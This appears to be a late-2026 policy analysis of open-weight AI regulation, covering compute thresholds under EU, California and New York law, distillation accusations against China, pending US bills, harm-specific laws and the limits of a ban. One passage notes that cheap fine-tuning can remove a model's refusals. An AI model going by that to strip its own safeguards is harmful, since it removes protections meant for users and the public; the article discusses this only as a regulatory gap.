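Each side would profit from its own advice. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines, and Hugging Face, Ollama and LM Studio, which all signed, depend on people being able to download weights. Google and OpenAI sell closed assistants but also publish small models. They abstained at first and signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic sells only closed models, and cheap open ones compete with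 them. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei accepts that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. His first two measures would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mandatory testing is less obviously self-serving because Anthropic would have to pay for it too, though a large company can afford it more easily than a small one.

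### Where legal duties begin

The main AI laws set their duties for developers by how much computation goes into training a model. A common estimate is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training software works out the correction. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

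6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | An 8B model trained this way |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Covered, with lighter duties if the licence is open |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 14 times too small |
| California and New York frontier laws | 10²⁶ | About 140 times too small |
| Laws against fraud and abusive images | None | Apply to the person who commits the offence |

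The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the maker publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence and doesn't charge for the model, only the last two duties apply. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The maker of such a model loses the open-source exemption and must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

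California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue over $500 million have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027.

The best small models could eventually reach the European threshold. A model with 28 billion parameters, like Muse Glimmer, would reach it with about 60 trillion training tokens. The American threshold is much further away. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, though reinforcement learning would also count toward the threshold.

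People who modify a model after release are even further from these thresholds. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who changes a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the 8B model, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens, enough to remove its refusals, takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one 500,000th of that threshold. So someone who uploads a model modified this way has no provider's duties for it. The Act's duties on users also don't apply to people who use an AI system for purely personal purposes.

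Distillation makes computation a poorer guide to a model's ability, because one model can learn useful skills from another with very little computation of its own. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation. Alpaca's training data and fine-tuning cost less than $600, far below that threshold.

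Chip controls that slow the training of frontier models would also hardly affect small models. An Nvidia H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that lower rate, 1,000 of them could train the 8B model in three weeks.

### The White House memorandum and the bills in Congress

Most federal action has concerned competition with China. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Anthropic had made the same accusation against three developers in February. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, NSTM-4 commits the government to sharing information about the campaigns with AI companies,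 helping those companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

The memorandum imposes no duties on anyone who publishes or downloads a model. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls for specific accountability mechanisms to supplement it. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a warning about "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The warning fits the memorandum's first commitment and may have resulted from it.

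According to Eadicicco's (2026) *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*, Kratsios also wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". "Strip" is misleading, because a student model never receives most of its teacher's safeguards. His claim that the copies don't fully replicate the originals, and match them only on some benchmarks, is better supported. China's foreign ministry called the American claims groundless, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*.

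The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee backed it unanimously in April. It would work like this:

1. Within 180 days, the government identifies the foreign entities that extracted abilities from American models, and the resellers that supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
2. It publishes a list of the attackers.
3. Officials vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it.
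4. The president may also block an attacker's property and its transactions with Americans.

This bill could affect local users even though it doesn't mention them. Just Security warns that if a lab were put on the Entity List, model platforms with commercial ties to it would have to screen their dealings with it. Full blocking would affect payments, hosting and licensing, and raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. If the government blocked Alibaba, for example, Hugging Face might have to stop hosting Qwen, and the status of the many models derived from Qwen would be uncertain. Anyone who already had Qwen on a laptop could still run it, whether or not that was legal.

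The Open-Source AI Leadership Act takes the opposite approach by promoting American open models. Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans, says it has passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It appears to be the bill that PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists as introduced on 27 August. The Commerce Department would support the use of American open models and publish comparisons of their adoption, cost, capabilities and performance with those of models from "foreign adversaries". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, accuses Congress of double standards for promoting one country's open models while publicising the risks of another's. The bill would fit existing policy, since the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) already tells national-security agencies to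 adapt commercial or open-source AI.

A third group of bills would regulate frontier developers. In June Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would make large frontier developers report critical safety incidents and stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that states could still pass general laws and regulate models after deployment, so state laws on fraud or companion chatbots would probably survive. Trahan and Obernolte later worked on the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting that bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

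None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers. Chip restrictions have a better chance because the leaders of both parties in the House support adding them to the annual defence bill.

### Laws against particular harms

Defrauding someone with the help of an 8-billion-parameter model is still fraud. The American wire fraud law predates language models by decades and allows up to 20 years in prison. Federal law on child abuse material already covers computer-generated images that look like photographs of real children. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images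 within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not require them to remove the models that can generate more.

Congress has bills that would add to these laws. In March 2026, the law firm Steptoe listed several, including the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which would raise penalties for financial crimes that involve AI, and a bill against AI-generated child pornography. None had got past introduction. Steptoe's August edition (Steptoe, 2026) also lists the SCAM Act, which would penalise online platforms that take payment for fraudulent adverts and make no reasonable effort to keep them out. A rule like this could work without anyone knowing which model wrote the advert, since the platform sees both the advert and the payment.

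These laws work only if someone finds the offender, which is harder when the model runs locally. Higher penalties for AI fraud do little if the police can't tell that AI was involved. Their evidence is more likely to be a bank transfer or a message, so investigators and payment companies matter more here than AI regulators. The laws also do little for a vulnerable user whose own chatbot encourages self-harm, because often nobody has committed a crime. Duties on app makers, such as California's, suit that case better.

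Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, goes further by making it an offence to possess an AI tool made to generate child sexual abuse images. The offence covers files on private computers, though the police still have to find them. Lawmakers can define such a tool by its purpose because nobody has a lawful reason to own one. A similar offence for language models that don't refuse harmful requests would also apply to people who use them lawfully.

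### What a ban could enforce

In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answers depend largely on whom the ban targets.

| Target of the ban | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| American developers | New open releases such as the next Gemma or gpt-oss | Models already public, and foreign developers |
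| Hosting sites | Most casual downloads | Foreign mirrors, file-sharing networks and memory sticks |
| American businesses that use Chinese models | Use by companies with contracts and auditors | Individuals and criminals |
| Companies that rent out servers | Most use of very large models | Anything that runs on a laptop |

The order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the servers. Nobody could carry out such an order for a model already on thousands of home computers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A model like Kimi K3 has some chokepoints because few people own machines that can run it, while a 4 GB model file has almost none.

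The United States tried to control small, useful software in the 1990s, when it treated strong encryption programs as weapons under its export rules. It investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. PGP stayed available throughout. The comparison with language models isn't exact, because encryption programs stay useful for a long time, whereas a model's knowledge goes out of date.

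Because of that difference, a ban on publishing would have some force over time. People would keep their current models, but these would fall behind if no new ones appeared. Chinese developers could still supply new ones unless their government stopped them, so an American ban might leave users with the same kind of model from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) warns against ceding the field to China and proposes a national effort to build safer open-weight models. The software industry is still lobbying against restrictions. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance had asked lawmakers to keep the models available, citing lower costs across many industries.
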